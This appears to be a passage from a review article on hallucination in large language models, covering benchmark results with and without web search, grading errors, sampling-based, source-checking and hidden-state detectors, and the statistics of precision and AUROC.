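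Unlike a quiz, the test has no list of right answers. For the first three fields, a program picks out claims that the model attached to a source and samples five from each reply. It then searches the web for the source, in up to five rounds, and can read full web pages and PDFs. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cites SimpleQA correctly but describes it as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper says that its answers should not change over time, so the claim fails the second check.

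The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims that the program could extract and check. This resembles errors per attempt, since abstentions and hedged remarks don't count as claims. For programming, the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and counts the whole reply as a hallucination if it finds even one. The average over the four fields therefore mixes rates per claim with a rate per reply.

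Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the questions in each of the first three fields and all 200 on programming. Here are the percentages for the two models that they tested both with and without web search:

| Model | Search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
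| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search greatly reduced hallucination on average, but GPT-5.2 hallucinated slightly more often with it on legal cases, as did Opus on programming. Both increases are small enough to be chance, so search made no clear difference in those two cases. Developers have since released several newer models, so the rates in the table are probably out of date.

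The rates can also include true statements and leave out false ones, so a rate of 60% for Opus doesn't mean that 60% of what it wrote was false. The judge is instructed to fail a reference if the citation gives the wrong year, and to fail a claim with three parts if the source supports only two. If a model correctly writes that Gauss was born in Braunschweig in 1777 but cites a real biography with the wrong year of publication, the sentence counts as a hallucination. Without search, the model has to recall such details from its weights, and few people could recall them from memory either. A false statement with no citation isn't counted, because the program extracts only claims that come with one.

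### What search changed

Fan and colleagues conclude that search sharply reduces invented references, but that supporting the content remains difficult. On research questions, reference failures fell with search from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Content failures fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus. Content failures fell less in proportion, but in percentage points they fell about as much as reference failures for GPT-5.2 and considerably more for Opus.

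These two rates overlap, because a paper that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

| Research questions, % of claims | Source missing or miscited | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
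| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2's gain came from citing real papers more often. It cited almost as many real papers that don't support the text as before, but because it cited more real papers in total, the share that didn't support the text fell from about 66% to 49%. These errors are harder to notice than a paper that doesn't exist, because someone has to read the paper to find them.

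Opus improved on both counts, possibly because it chose easier sources. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited far more encyclopedic pages than GPT, which more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from links in their search results. A model that has only a paper's title and abstract must fill in the rest from its weights or leave it out.

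### Errors that carry over between turns

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each new reply takes the whole conversation as input. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without thinking later repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first turn (20%). Opus repeated 10 of 256 (4%), and the other five models fell between these two rates or slightly below Opus.

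Some wrong references were repeated, but most were not, so repetition may explain only part of the rise. Follow-up questions may also be harder, because they ask for more detail about a subject whose main points the model has already covered. An experiment could separate the two explanations by correcting the first reply before asking the second question. In programming the trend was the opposite, because conversations tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function, which left fewer opportunities for invention.

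### Errors in answer keys and judges

Every one of these percentages includes mistakes by the human or automated graders. These mistakes hardly matter when models perform badly, but they matter more as models improve. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, and a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with web search. A perfect model would presumably score about 97%, so more than half of GPT-5 Thinking's apparent errors could be errors in the test.

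An answer key with the same fault rate would be a serious problem for AA-Omniscience, where Argon gives wrong answers to only 2% to 4% of questions. Removing easy questions raises the fault rate, because a question that nearly all models get right almost certainly has a correct key. If 180 of the original 6,000 questions had a wrong key and all of them were among the remaining 3,000, the share would have doubled from 3% to 6%, unless someone corrected them.

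Long answers need a judge, usually another language model. To check theirs, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students mark about 120 claims from ten replies to research questions, which took the students around ten hours. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content. The table compares three automated judges with the labels the students settled on together.

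| Judge | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an older method | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE reads only the snippets that a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim when the supporting passage is further down the page. The new judge reads full texts but narrows them to about 1,500 words, so it can presumably miss supporting passages too. It disagreed with the students about the content of roughly one claim in eight. If all such disagreements ran in one direction, the true rate could be about 18% or about 42% when the measured rate is 30%.

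Such errors may not affect Claude and GPT equally, which could change their ranking. A judge given 1,500 words of a source will find the relevant passage more easily in an encyclopedia entry than in a forty-page paper, so its errors could count against GPT more than Claude. Checking this would require a larger sample of both models' replies, marked by people. The judge also couldn't open the links that Google's search service supplies for Gemini, so Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search.

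Changing the model that grades a test can change published scores even when the tested models stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade its tests with one chosen for its agreement with people. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

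Other rankings rely entirely on a detector. Since 2023, the company Vectara has tracked how often models add unsupported material when given a source text, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Its original leaderboard used its own detection model, HHEM, but the limitations of such detectors led the company to look for a better method. Because this leaderboard measures faithfulness to a supplied text, its rates can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience.

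### What predicts errors

How well known a subject is seems to be among the best predictors of how often a model hallucinates about it. According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 models without a search engine can have hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics. GPT-5 Thinking, also without search, had a rate of 87% on HalluHard's research questions. The two tests also differ in their marking and citation requirements, so obscurity can't account for the whole difference.

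Comparing programming languages is cleaner, because the task and the marking stay the same. Python is far more widely used than Scala or Elixir, so models have presumably been trained on much more of it. Of the 17 model configurations that Fan and colleagues tested, 15 hallucinated least in Python. DeepSeek's chat model hallucinated in 49% of its replies about Python and 83% of those about Elixir.

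Fan and colleagues tested models with 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and some about invented ones. A typical pair is *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and the invented *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items and to answer wrongly about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains just enough about an obscure real title to make a guess worthwhile, but nothing about an invented one. They add that Bang and colleagues made a similar observation with *HalluLens*.

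This explanation is plausible, but the invented items may also be recognizable as fake. "Mount Everbriar", which the same experiment used for geography, sounds like a place in a fantasy novel. A made-up paper called *Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials* sounds more realistic, so the effect may well depend on how convincing the inventions are. The result is at least consistent with the singleton theorem, which bounds a base model's error rate using facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

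Larger models generally did better on HalluHard. The average hallucination rate fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5, and from 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60% for the more capable Opus. General ability predicts results less reliably than size. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's overall index but badly on AA-Omniscience, where the older Llama 3.1 405B scored well. Its 405 billion parameters may hold more facts, which would not help with reasoning problems. Artificial Analysis likewise suggested that size might explain why xAI's Grok 4 led on accuracy in 2025. Claude models, however, had the lowest hallucination rates, so size may help a model know the answer more than it helps the model recognise when it doesn't.

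Writing out their reasoning before answering doesn't consistently make models hallucinate less. Turning reasoning on lowered the average hallucination rate from 72% to 65% for GPT-5 and from 59% to 54% for GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek's reasoning model was no better than its chat model. When GPT-5 wrote Python, reasoning raised its rate from 29% to 35%. Increasing the reasoning effort didn't steadily lower the rate. On legal cases, for example, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 46% with no reasoning, then 29%, 34% and 26% at low, medium and high effort.

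Longer reasoning also tended to produce longer answers, which give a model more chances to be wrong. Opus's hallucination rate on legal cases was nearly the same at low effort (46.2%) and high effort (44.8%), but the number of claims in the sample rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 550 to 650. The true difference is probably larger, since the sample includes at most five claims per reply. Even a low error rate per claim can make an error likely in a long reply. If each claim had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a reply with ten claims would have a 65% chance of containing at least one error.

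Sampling temperature made almost no difference. Opus averaged 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1, and GLM-4.7, an openly available model, varied by less than half a point across three settings. So always taking the most probable token doesn't seem to reduce errors.

### From question types to single answers

Knowing the type of question helps someone decide when to be careful, but it helps much less in telling whether a particular answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about obscure subjects and gets 40% wrong, and answers 500 about famous subjects and gets 5% wrong. A detector that flags every answer about an obscure subject catches 200 of the 225 errors, a recall of 89%, but it also flags 300 correct answers, so its precision is only 40%. Its AUROC is 0.75, which seems respectable for a method that doesn't use the content of the answer. But because the detector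 gives every answer about an obscure subject the same score, it can't separate the 200 wrong ones from the 300 right ones.

Real users would find it harder than this, because they have to judge what is obscure. Fan and colleagues point out that obscurity depends on each model's training data. A paper with six citations may appear in full in one model's data and not at all in another's, and a river that everyone in Braunschweig knows may rarely appear in either.

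## Experiments on detecting hallucinations from answers and sources

To tell which of a model's answers about obscure subjects are wrong, a detector needs evidence about each answer. Researchers have looked for this evidence by asking the model the same question again and by checking the answer against documents.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that samples its tokens at random may answer the same question differently each time. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) used this variation to detect hallucinations without a database or access to the model's token probabilities. The idea is that a model usually repeats a fact it has learned but varies the details it makes up. In the usual procedure, as *SAC3* (2023) describes it, the model answers once at a low temperature, then answers the same prompt several more times at a higher one. A program then scores the first answer from 0, if the others agree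 with it, to 1, if they disagree.

*SelfCheckGPT* tried five ways of comparing the answers, from counting shared word sequences to asking a language model. Comparing words alone is risky, because "the Oker" and "It's a river called the Oker" look different but mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning. As the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains the method, a program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups:

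$$H=-\sum_m p_m\ln p_m$$

In the simplest version, $p_m$ is the share of samples with meaning $m$. Suppose a model answers the question about Braunschweig ten times, naming the Oker six times, the Oder three times and the Oste once. The entropy is $-(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.3+0.1\ln0.1)$, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same river and 2.30 if each named a different one. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded sentences about the Oker would also score 2.30.

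This entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it would still be 0.90 if six answers named the Oder and three the Oker. A score in the style of *SelfCheckGPT* is calculated for each answer. If the score is the share of samples that disagree with it, the Oker gets 0.4, the Oder 0.7 and the Oste 0.9.

According to the clinical review, semantic entropy was consistently better at spotting errors than measures based on single tokens. A model that declined the questions with high entropy was also more accurate on the rest. However, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) claim to detect only confabulations, their term for hallucinations in which the wrong answer is arbitrary. Kim and colleagues (2026) use the word differently. If a model says "the Oder" on one try and "the Oker" on most others, it confabulates by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. By Kim and colleagues' definition, its error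 is a semantic illusion, because the model can produce the right answer.

### Wrong answers that do not vary

If all ten samples wrongly name the Oder, the entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. No entropy threshold can separate the two cases, because a detector that flagged this question would also flag every question on which the model always gives the same correct answer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such cases self-consistent errors. Errors that vary between samples became much less common as models got larger, but self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased. This could make sampling less useful as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 80 varying errors and 20 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 30 and 20. The larger model makes half as many errors, but the share that sampling can't detect doubles from 20% to 40%.

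All four types of detector tested in the paper struggled with these errors. Adding a second model helped, because different models often make different self-consistent errors. The detector combined both models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, test another approach that needs only two answers. The model answers once normally, then again while a program blocks any word that would repeat the first answer, forcing the model to use its next most probable option. When asked for the capital of France with "Paris" blocked, one model kept returning to the name and at one point produced "(drumroll please)... Par-ee". Abdeen and colleagues record six features of this resistance, such as the number of blocked tokens and how probable they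 were, and train a classifier to use them to predict whether the first answer was wrong.

Resistance shows how strongly a model prefers an answer, not whether the answer is true. In Abdeen and colleagues' example of low confidence, a model was asked for the last US state to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition. It answered Mississippi, then switched to Utah after only two rejections. But Mississippi is correct, since it kept its statewide ban until 1966. A detector that relied on resistance would tend to flag this correct answer and to accept a popular myth that the model kept trying to repeat.

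### Checking claims against sources

A detector that consults documents can catch an error however consistently the model repeats it. *FActScore* (2023) does this for long answers in two steps. A language model splits the answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. A second program then checks each statement against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. The score for an answer $y$ is

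$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of claims in }y\text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in }y}$$

The split greatly affects the score. For example, the sentence "Gauss was born in Braunschweig in 1777 and died in Berlin in 1855" has one error, since he died in Göttingen.

| How the sentence is split | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Birth and death | 2 | 1 | 50% |
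| Place and year of each | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Place and year of each, plus "Gauss was born" and "Gauss died" | 6 | 5 | 83% |

A program that splits text more finely can therefore make a model look better without any change in what the model wrote. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test detectors, add that programs differ in which claims they select for checking. They conclude that scores from different splitting procedures aren't interchangeable. Converting verdicts on claims into verdicts on sentences would reduce the problem but locate errors less precisely.

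*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. The second seems the least realistic, because a wrong dose in an answer about a medicine would count the same as a wrong year of approval. The method also counts a true claim as unsupported if the source doesn't mention it.

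*FActScore* measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by making fewer, safer claims. An answer with a single correct claim scores 100%. *FactReasoner* (2025) also reports $F_1@K$, which combines precision with the number of supported claims up to a target $K$. Someone still has to set $K$ by deciding how many facts a good answer should contain. In the paper's worked example, an answer has 14 claims and a precision of 0.43, so 6 are supported. With a target of 7, recall is 6/7, or 0.86, and the harmonic mean of precision and recall is 0.57. An answer with a single correct claim would have perfect precision but a recall of only 1/7, so it would score 0.25.

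An answer can mislead even when every claim in it checks out. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about Dick Hanley, a name that belongs to more than one person. The paragraph combines facts about different people as though they concerned one man, but it scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each statement separately. Splitting the paragraph into claims removes the connections between them, which a checker would need to find the error.

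### Which errors the detectors catch

Kim and colleagues used their two small models to re-test 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They asked the methods' developers to run the experiments, so mistakes in reimplementing the methods are unlikely to explain poor results. The table shows how the seven methods that estimate the model's uncertainty performed on questions the models got wrong. The labels come from the rewording test, with and without the added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

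| Seven uncertainty-based methods | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hallucination score, doubt not invited | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Mean hallucination score, doubt invited | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, doubt not invited | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed, doubt invited | 50% | 36% | 31% |

Questions labeled "expressed uncertainty" got the highest scores in both cases. Kim and colleagues conclude that these methods detect expressed doubt better than hallucination, since their definition of hallucination excludes hedged answers.

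The labels make this conclusion weaker than it looks. When the model was invited to express doubt, more than nine in ten of the questions labeled "expressed uncertainty" got that label only because of the invitation. For these questions, the model's answer to the original prompt was still confident and wrong, so a user would want a detector to flag it. The conclusion applies more directly to the questions that had the label without the invitation, but there are very few of these.

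Detectors miss half of all confabulations once doubt is invited, but by then only 4% of the errors are confabulations. Combining the miss rates with the share of errors under each label shows that the detectors miss about 35 of every 100 errors. Of these, 23 are semantic illusions, 10 have the label "expressed uncertainty" and 2 are confabulations. The total is also 35 when doubt isn't invited, since only the labels differ.

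The methods differed widely around these averages. The 50% average has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across only seven methods, so some must have missed far more than half of these confabulations and others far fewer. Miss rates also mean little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every answer would miss no confabulations.

Kim and colleagues' results on correction are clearer. When the prompt didn't invite doubt, the uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. The labels explain some of this gap, because a method that only asks the question again will almost never correct an error that persisted through the rewording test. But Kim and colleagues point out that the methods were given only the original prompt, and that the gap also appears with methods that change the model's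 internal computation rather than the wording.

Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, and no other group of methods got well above zero. Even these methods did better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, possibly because the text they supplied often lacked the missing fact. They also flagged all three kinds of error at similar rates, which leads to unnecessary lookups of facts that the model could have recalled with a different prompt.

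The best signal depended on the type of error. Words of doubt in the answer were best for detecting expressed uncertainty and worst for detecting confabulations, which contain no such words. Agreement between samples helped most in correcting semantic illusions. Hidden states were the best uncertainty signal for detecting confabulations. These comparisons use groups of two, three and four methods, and two methods belong to more than one group, so a single unusual method could change the ranking.

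### Disagreement about which answers are wrong

The results of any such test depend on which answers are labeled wrong. A common shortcut for labeling answers is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Its score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words that match and the fraction of the reference's words that match. Researchers often count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3.

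This rule works badly on the question about Braunschweig. If the reference is "the Oker", the wrong answer "the Oder" matches one word of two and scores 0.5, so the rule labels it correct. The answer "The river that flows through the centre of Braunschweig is the Oker" matches both words but is twelve words long, so it scores only 0.29 and the rule labels it a hallucination.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared such labels with human judgement on 200 answers from a Mistral model. The annotators agreed well with one another (kappa 0.80). When ROUGE labeled an answer a hallucination, they usually agreed, but it missed many answers that they considered hallucinated. A language model acting as judge caught considerably more of the hallucinated answers. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE probably makes fewer mistakes on an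 ordinary sample.

A detector that flags "the Oder" would lose points for a false alarm under the ROUGE rule, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to accept similar mistakes. Abdeen and colleagues still used the 0.3 rule in 2026 to train their classifier. They report that the classifier beats existing methods with much less computation. The saving in computation doesn't depend on the labels, but someone should repeat the accuracy comparison with better labels.

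Human annotators can agree that a sentence is wrong and still disagree about which words are wrong. In "Gauss died in Berlin", one person might mark "Berlin" and another "died in Berlin". If the second marking is the reference, a detector that marks "Berlin" scores 0 on exact match. It scores 0.6 on character F1, which measures overlap, because it found 6 of the 14 characters and marked no others. It scores 1 on a measure that accepts any marking inside the reference.

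Belikova and Rykov studied this kind of disagreement in Mu-SHROOM, a data set that keeps each annotator's markings separate. They used 154 English examples with 1,665 sets of markings. When two annotators marked different stretches of the same text, one person's markings lay inside the other's 22% of the time. They also treated each annotator in turn as a detector and compared that person's markings with those of the other annotators.

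| Measure | Against what most of the others marked | Against everything any of the others marked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (F1) | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Character overlap (F1) | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Containment (F1) | 0.41 | 0.75 |

A detector that scored only 0.29 on exact matches could therefore be about as good as a person. Belikova and Rykov propose the containment measure, but they also show that a detector can get a perfect score by marking a single character inside each wrong passage, which covers only 3% of the text it should have found. They recommend reporting containment together with a measure of overlap.

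In another of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the answer key marks characters, words, names or whole sentences, each with its usual measure. Someone who saw only the lowest and highest scores would conclude that they came from two detectors, one nearly useless and the other perfect.

### New data and new tasks

Test sets also differ in how their errors came about. Some contain errors that models made in ordinary use. In others, researchers provoked the errors, for instance by withholding a document the model needed, or planted them by rewriting true text. Belikova and Rykov warn that a detector may learn to recognise traces of the rewriting.

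In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a detector on HaluEval, a test set for which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers on request. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.977 on other HaluEval examples. On biomedical claims paired with research abstracts, it fell to 0.515, barely better than chance, because it labeled nearly every claim as hallucinated.

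Chundru and Biswas also removed the source texts from the HaluEval examples. The detector became much worse at judging summaries, with its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) falling from 0.96 to 0.73. On short questions, the score fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. They take the overall drop as evidence that the detector compares an answer with its source. That seems right for summaries, but on short questions the detector evidently did almost as well by judging whether the answer sounded made up. A model already trained on biomedical papers did better on the biomedical claims after further training, with an AUROC of 0.81, though the test had only 106 examples.

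*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 language models could detect hallucinations. Its test set, HaluCheck, has about 42,000 pairs of sound and altered texts in English and Chinese. The alterations range from obvious to subtle, such as changing the year a song was composed from 1941 to 1942. The models have to detect whether a text contains a hallucination, mark the wrong words and correct them. An answer of "uncertain" earns half a point, so giving it every time scores 50%, the same as guessing.

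Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% on altered and unaltered English texts about real subjects, and most of the other models scored between 50% and 70%. Models earned half a point for answering "uncertain". GPT-5 Mini gave that answer for 56% of the texts and was right about 84% of the others, for a score of 65%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82% and almost never abstained, so GPT-5 Mini was slightly more reliable than Gemini 3 Flash when it gave a verdict.

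Identifying which words were wrong was harder. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 73% on this task and Gemini 3 Flash had 60%, while the twelve models from other developers scored between 20% and 47%. A model may therefore correctly detect that an answer contains an error but flag the wrong words. Web search and written-out reasoning both helped the Qwen models find errors, and search generally helped more.

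HaluCheck also includes encyclopedia-style texts about invented subjects, on which recall can be misleading. In English, GPT-5.4 had a recall of only 54%, compared with 97% for GPT-5 Mini, but neither model accepted any of the texts as genuine. The entire difference comes from "uncertain" answers, which earn half a point. GPT-5.4 answered "uncertain" for 92% of the texts and called the other 8% hallucinated. Because every text in this part is fake, a model that labeled every text hallucinated would get 100% recall.

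Models had the most trouble with records of agents, which are programs in which a language model plans steps and uses tools such as a search engine. In one example, a user asks for a flight from London to Paris, but the agent searches for flights to Berlin and presents the result as a flight to Paris. A detector has to notice the error and trace it back to the search. The best model scored 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. The other thirteen models scored between 46% and 55% in Chinese, about the same as guessing. Errors in an agent's plan were harder to detect than errors in its use of tools or its reading of their results.

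Faulty labels may account for some of this. When Qiu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, only 84% of the planted errors in the Chinese agent records were valid, compared with 92% in the English ones and about 98% in ordinary text. Still, that many faulty labels wouldn't reduce a good detector to guessing.

Qiu and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on 5,000 examples each of Chinese text, English text and English agent records. The models improved on new HaluCheck examples. On test sets from other researchers, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. Training presumably taught them what HaluCheck's errors look like as well as how to find errors.

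The HaluCheck paper argues that planted errors are a useful substitute for natural ones because models' scores on the two are strongly correlated. The text results support this well: across the 14 models, the correlation in accuracy was 0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in English. For agents it was only 0.17, although recall correlated strongly (0.87). An accuracy ranking on HaluCheck's agent records is therefore a poor guide to which model would do best on errors that agents really make.

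### When errors are rare

Qiu and colleagues planted errors partly because natural hallucinations are relatively infrequent. Their test set, like HaluEval, contains equal numbers of sound and hallucinated examples. This even split makes testing efficient but gives a misleading idea of how far someone can trust a flag in ordinary use.

Take again a detector that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 5% of a model's 1,000 claims are false, it flags 40 of the 50 false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones, so its precision is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of claims that are false, $r$ the recall and $a$ the false-alarm rate,

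$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+a(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of claims that are false | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 7% |

The top row corresponds to a balanced test set. As models improve, fewer of their claims are false, so the lower rows apply. A smaller share of the detector's flags are then correct, even though the detector hasn't changed. To reach 80% precision when 5% of claims are false, this detector would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of true claims to about 1%.

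The detector could still be useful to an editor, who could check the 135 flagged claims instead of all 1,000. The flagged claims contain four-fifths of the errors, and only 10 of the 865 unflagged claims are false, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all claims. But a chatbot that automatically deleted every flagged claim would remove 95 true statements along with 40 false ones.

Attaching a warning to a whole reply whenever any claim in it is flagged would be even worse. If a reply contains thirty true claims and the detector has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, the reply has a 96% chance of carrying a warning.

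## Experiments that look inside the model to predict and explain hallucinations

Most of the detectors in the previous section used text, either the model's own answers or outside documents. Anyone who runs an open model can also record its hidden states at each token and layer. Researchers use these hidden states to predict errors before the model starts to answer, detect them as it writes, and explain why they happen.

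A method that achieves one of these aims may not achieve another. Before a model answers the question about Braunschweig, a program can estimate the risk of a mistake and run a web search if the risk is high. It can't predict whether random sampling will produce "Oker" or "Oder", so detecting the mistake itself requires checking the word after it appears. Either warning could be reliable just because it reflects a simple fact, such as the river being small, without explaining how the model produced the wrong name.

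### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. To build one, a researcher asks a model many questions with known answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and records the hidden state at a chosen token and layer. In Llama 3.1 8B this is a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers. The simplest probe gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

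$$\Pr(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until wrong answers tend to get high probabilities and right answers low ones. The language model doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on answers left out of training.

Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), found the strongest signal at the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Oker", and a weaker one at the end of the reply. LOTUS, a detector from October 2026, uses the whole answer instead of selecting particular tokens. For each number in nine middle layers, it records the highest value anywhere in the answer, the usual range, and how much the number changes from one layer to the next. It compresses these measurements into 896 numbers, which a set of 200 decision trees turns into a score (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, *LLM Hallucination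 Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, 2026).

LOTUS reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.92 on two models and four sets of questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.52 to 0.63 on the same answers, but the comparison may understate its performance. Sharma and colleagues generated the answers with a form of beam search, which favours the most probable sequences and so distorts the answer frequencies that semantic entropy relies on.

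LOTUS scores an answer once it is complete. Obeso and colleagues, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), built probes that score each token as the model writes. To label the training data, a language model with web search checked the names, dates and references in long answers. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A chatbot could use such a probe to underline a doubtful name before the sentence ends. But labels for invented names don't cover false sentences in which every name is real.

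### What a good AUROC does and doesn't prove

Suppose a researcher collects ten answers to each question and assigns three-quarters of all answers to training at random. The chance that all ten answers to a question land on the same side is only about 6% ($0.75^{10}+0.25^{10}$), so nearly every test question also appears in training. A probe can then score well by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong. Sharma and colleagues measured this by testing LOTUS and an older hidden-state detector, HARP, both ways on answers from Qwen2.5 7B:

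| Detector and test set | AUROC, no shared questions | AUROC, shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| LOTUS, NQ-Open | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| HARP, NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| LOTUS, TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| HARP, TruthfulQA | 0.78 | 0.85 |

HARP's released code splits the data by answer, and that split produces the figures on the right. A new detector could therefore look worse than HARP only because its developers tested it more carefully.

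Separating the questions doesn't fully solve the problem. The detector in the earlier example, which flags every answer about an obscure subject, had an AUROC of 0.75. It would score only 0.5 on within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question. LOTUS scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on this measure, so it does more than recognise hard questions.

However, a classifier trained on a model's internal layers may get much of its information from the wording of the answers. A model's embedding layer turns each token into numbers before any other layer has processed it, so it represents the words of an answer but not how the model arrived at them. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, a simple classifier using only this layer reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the best middle layer. On TyDiQA, where each question comes with a passage containing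 the answer, it reached about 0.77, compared with 0.89. The words alone therefore accounted for most of the improvement over chance. The middle layers add some information, but a high AUROC is weak evidence of an internal signal for truth unless researchers also report the AUROC from the words alone.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the hidden states of wrong answers vary along about one and a half times as many directions as those of right answers to the same questions. A question with one right answer has many wrong ones, so wrong answers should vary more even if the model isn't in a special state when it makes an error. The contrast was largest in the embedding layer, which fits this explanation.

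Even a perfect AUROC would only show that the hidden states contain information about errors, not that the model's later computation uses it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, in which researchers change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, combined probing-style measurements with interventions. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested whether the Gemma 2 models could complete facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

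A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. They therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each pattern $d_j$ is called a feature, and $a_j$ is its activity, which is zero for most features at any moment. For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues calculated the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the same share for unknown names. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", none of which exist.

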